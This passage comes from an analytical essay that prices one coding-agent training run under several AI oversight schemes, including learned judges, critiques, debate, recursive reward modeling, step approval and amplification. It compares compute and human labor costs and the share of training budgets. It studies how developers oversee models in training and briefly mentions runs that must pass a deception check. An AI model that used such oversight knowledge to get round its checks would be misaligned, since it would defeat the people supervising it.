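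Experts are still needed where the AI judge is no better than the model being trained, and to test independently whether training has worked. Their work is the most expensive human labor, so total spending can rise while the number of human labels falls. A developer who replaces 100,000 crowd labels at $0.67 each with 10,000 expert judgments at $10 each buys 90% fewer judgments but pays $100,000 instead of $67,000. The growth of companies like Mercor is therefore compatible with AI making most judgments. For the alignment schemes, this means a low f is realistic, but h and w will probably rise for the judgments people still make.

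## One training run priced under each scheme

Pricing the same job under each scheme is the most direct way to compare them. Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 100,000 judged answers, each a complete attempt at a programming task. The budget is illustrative. Its token prices and wages are from late 2026, but the other values are assumptions, and some of them can change how the schemes rank.

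### The assumed values

OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the company's leading model. The budget therefore sets the token price, c, at $40 per million, twenty times the price in the earlier examples. A developer that runs its own model doesn't pay the list price, so its compute cost is probably lower.

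Benchmark costs give a rough estimate of g, the length of an answer. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports that running the model through nine benchmarks cost $3,013 and produced 42 million output tokens. At the model's price of $50 per million output tokens, output made up about 70% of the cost. The average task cost $1.67, so if the same share applies, a task took about 23,000 output tokens. This estimate is imprecise because the average is weighted. With g rounded to 20,000 tokens, one answer costs 80 cents.

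*AI Training Coding Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) shows a median advertised rate of $60 an hour for people who evaluate code. Suppliers such as Mercor keep 30–40% of their revenue, according to the research firm Sacra, so a $60 wage costs the developer about $90 an hour, and w is $1.50 a minute.

The time an expert needs to judge a program is the least certain input. In the studies described earlier, people took under two minutes to compare short summaries and 50 minutes to write a critique of code. The budget assumes 20 minutes, or $30 per judgment, and has people judge 1% of the answers. The schemes differ as follows:

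- **Baseline:** Automatic tests score every answer, and nobody judges any.
- **Learned judge alone:** A model writes a 2,000-token verdict on each answer. The next three schemes also use such a judge.
- **Single critique:** A copy of the agent writes a 10,000-token critique before the verdict.
- **Debate with full turns:** There are four turns of 10,000 tokens, and a person needs 30 minutes to judge the debate.
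- **Recursive reward modeling:** One shared helper trains on 100,000 reports of 5,000 tokens, with a 500-token verdict on each. People judge 1% of the reports, at 20 minutes each, and use four reports whenever they judge one of the agent's answers.
- **One-step approval:** An answer has 20 steps, and a learned overseer writes 500 tokens about each. A person who checks an answer needs two minutes per step.
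- **Imitative amplification:** Ten sub-answers, each as long as the final answer, go into every training target. People write 1% of the targets, at an hour each.

| Scheme | Compute multiplier m | Minutes per checked answer | Compute cost | Human cost | Total | Multiple of baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.0 | none | $80,000 | $0 | $80,000 | 1.0 |
| Learned judge alone | 1.1 | 20 | $88,000 | $30,000 | $118,000 | 1.5 |
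| Single critique | 1.6 | 20 | $128,000 | $30,000 | $158,000 | 2.0 |
| Recursive reward modeling | 1.4 | 40, including a helper's report | $111,000 | $60,000 | $171,000 | 2.1 |
| One-step approval | 1.5 | 40 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $180,000 | 2.3 |
| Debate with full turns | 3.1 | 30 | $248,000 | $45,000 | $293,000 | 3.7 |
| Imitative amplification | 11 | 60 | $880,000 | $90,000 | $970,000 | 12.1 |

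The baseline is available only for tasks that a program can check. For other tasks, a rival has to use something like the learned judge, and a single critique then costs only a third more than the rival pays.

Amplification looks worst because of the assumption that each of the ten sub-answers is as long as the final answer. If the sub-answers are only that long together, as they might be when a large program is split into modules, m falls from 11 to 2. The total is then $250,000, less than for a full debate.

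The $128,000 compute estimate for the single critique may seem too low. The Google DeepMind team also trained its critic, which helped raise m to about 4.7. At that value, the compute would cost $376,000. Training the critic would make the full debate more expensive too.

These multipliers cover only the text the models write. If the critic and the judge each read their material once at full price, the single critique costs another $40,000. For one-step approval, the overseer should see everything that came before each step, so it rereads the earlier steps every time. At full price this would add $168,000, more than the $120,000 the scheme otherwise spends on compute. Providers charge much less for text that the same model has recently processed ($0.40 per million tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra), which reduces the extra cost to about $24,000.

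GPT-6.2 Sol costs a quarter as much per token as Astra, but switching to it saves less than one might expect. Using it only for the verdicts in the single-critique scheme would save $6,000. Using it for the critiques as well would save $36,000, but Elasky and colleagues found that an opponent helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Changing one input at a time

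The share of answers that people judge affects the ranking most. The next table varies this share and, in the last column, triples the time each judgment takes.

| Scheme | People judge 0.1% | People judge 1% | People judge 10% | 1%, with judgments three times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned judge alone | $91,000 | $118,000 | $388,000 | $178,000 |
| Single critique | $131,000 | $158,000 | $428,000 | $218,000 |
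| Recursive reward modeling | $116,000 | $171,000 | $718,000 | $291,000 |
| One-step approval | $126,000 | $180,000 | $720,000 | $300,000 |
| Debate with full turns | $253,000 | $293,000 | $698,000 | $383,000 |
| Imitative amplification | $889,000 | $970,000 | $1,780,000 | $1,150,000 |

When people judge 0.1% of the answers, recursive reward modeling and one-step approval are cheaper than a single critique. At 10%, both cost more than a full debate, because they use twice as much human time per judged answer as a single critique. Labor costs more than compute once people judge about 2% of the answers under either of these schemes, 4.3% under a single critique, 5.5% under a full debate and 9.8% under amplification.

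If the share stays at 1%, judging a single critique would have to take 85 minutes before labor cost more than compute. High enough wages would also make labor the larger cost. Mercor says its experts earn more than $95 an hour on average, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise rates of up to $400 for attorneys. At that top rate, a 20-minute judgment costs $200 including the supplier's fee, so a thousand judgments cost $200,000, against $128,000 for the compute. A scheme that spends more on compute than on labor for code may therefore do the reverse for law.

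Each extra turn in a debate adds $45,000, of which $40,000 is compute. The total is $203,000 with two turns and $473,000 with eight. The three turns after the first critique cost $135,000. If these later speeches changed only 1–6% of verdicts, as Elasky and colleagues found where debate helped, the developer would pay $23 to $135 for each of 1,000 to 6,000 changed verdicts, with no gain in accuracy. The same $135,000 would buy 4,500 more human judgments, raising the share of answers that people judge from 1% to 5.5%. The later turns could still be worth paying for if they make training more stable.

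### Longer tasks

Models differ widely in how much they write. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra used a fifth as many tokens as Claude Opus 5 on coding tasks and scored about the same. A developer whose agent writes five times as much pays five times as much for compute but not necessarily more for labor.

Some professional tasks are also much longer than the one in the budget. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* puts Claude Opus 5's cost at $10.41 to $17.79 per task on a knowledge-work benchmark. At $10 per attempt, 100,000 attempts cost $1 million. If everything else, including the time people need, grew in proportion, the multiples in the first table would stay the same.

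But a longer task does not necessarily need longer criticism. A critique and verdict of the same length as before would add only $48,000, or about 5%. The critic and the judge must also read the attempt, however. If the whole $10 were spent on writing, each attempt would be 250,000 tokens long, and reading every attempt twice would add $400,000 at the full price or $20,000 at the discounted price. So the overhead on long tasks depends mostly on how much the overseers have to read.

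One-step approval doesn't benefit in this way, because a longer task has more steps. An attempt of 250,000 tokens has 250 steps, so a person needs more than eight hours to check them all. If people check 1% of the attempts, labor costs $750,000 and the overseer's writing costs another $500,000, which leaves the total at 2.25 times the baseline. Larger steps would reduce this cost but are less safe.

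### Falling token prices

Human time becomes a larger share of the total as tokens get cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. Applied to the single critique, with wages and judging time unchanged, this gives:

| | Compute cost | Human cost | Human share |
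|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | $128,000 | $30,000 | 19% |
| One year later | $9,800 | $30,000 | 75% |
| Two years later | $760 | $30,000 | 98% |

As token prices fall, the job gets cheaper with a single critique, but the scheme becomes less competitive with automatic tests. After one year, the baseline costs about $6,200 and the single critique $39,800, so the ratio between them rises from 2.0 to 6.5. One-step approval then costs about $69,000, more than a full debate at $64,000. To keep the ratio from rising, a developer would have to reduce human checks roughly as fast as token prices fall.

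This rate of decline is probably too fast for a developer that always trains its strongest model. Roodman and Bye measure the lowest cost of reaching a fixed score, but a developer at the frontier keeps moving to better models, whose prices have fallen much more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, which launched at two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also cut its price by 20% between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

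Even for a fixed score, the rate at which the price falls varies. Roodman and Bye find that it starts at about 75-fold a year and slows to 4.7-fold after two years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a separate estimate of only 3.2-fold a year for one set of competition math problems. At that rate, after one year, human time would make up 43% of the cost of a single critique instead of 75%. One reader of the Epoch AI article argued that finished work also requires retries, a verifier and a person who signs off, so its price should fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark score. Oversight during training mostly consists of this kind of work.

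### The extra cost in a whole training budget

A scheme that doubles the cost of one stage may hardly matter if the stage is small. If reinforcement learning takes a share s of all training compute and the scheme applies to all of it, total compute rises by

s × (m − 1).

Published values for s are scarce. For DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, s works out to 3.6% of pretraining and reinforcement learning together. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) still described the data on scaling up reinforcement learning as thin. The other two shares in this table are therefore assumptions.

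| Scheme | Share of 3.6% (R1-Zero) | Share of 20% | Share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive reward modeling | +1.4% | +8% | +19% |
| One-step approval | +1.8% | +10% | +25% |
| Single critique | +2.2% | +12% | +30% |
| Debate with full turns | +7.6% | +42% | +105% |
| Imitative amplification | +36% | +200% | +500% |

Every scheme except amplification adds less than 8% to training compute with a share like R1-Zero's. With an even split, a full debate more than doubles training compute. A developer could also use the scheme only for tasks without automatic tests, which would shrink the increase in proportion.

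The example job costs very little. Its 100,000 answers would last only 130 training steps in the reinforcement learning setup of Khatri and colleagues. A run a thousand times larger, with 100 million answers, would cost $78 million more with a single critique than with automatic tests: $48 million for compute and $30 million for 333,000 hours of human work. A full debate would add $213 million, and amplification would add $890 million.

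According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The single critique would add less than 1% to that, the full debate about 2% and amplification about 9%. Each would be a larger share of the training budget alone, because the $10 billion also covers running models for customers. Even the single critique, at $78 million, would be a noticeable expense for a smaller company.

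### Costs outside the formula

A scheme that makes the finished agent weaker can cost more after training than during it. Suppose the agent always needs two attempts to do what a rival does in one. At 80 cents per attempt, every 100,000 customer tasks then cost an extra $80,000, as much as the baseline training run.

Failed runs raise the total cost. If one run in four passes its deception check and the developer repeats only this stage until a run passes, the single critique costs $632,000 on average instead of $158,000.

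Research time could easily cost more than the example job. Spending $1 million to get debate to train reliably would exceed every total in the first table. This cost matters less for large runs, because a team can reuse what it built. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that most of the cost of developing InstructGPT didn't depend on the size of the model.

The formula also leaves out differences in the accuracy of verdicts. Suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and a judge errs at random in a share e of cases. The average difference in reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to 1 − 2e, and the developer needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many answers for an equally clear signal. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% errors and 2.8 times as many with 20%. If adding a critique cut the learned judge's errors from 20% to 10%, the full cost would fall from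 about $328,000 to $247,000, even though each answer would cost more.

Extra answers don't make up for errors that the judge makes consistently.
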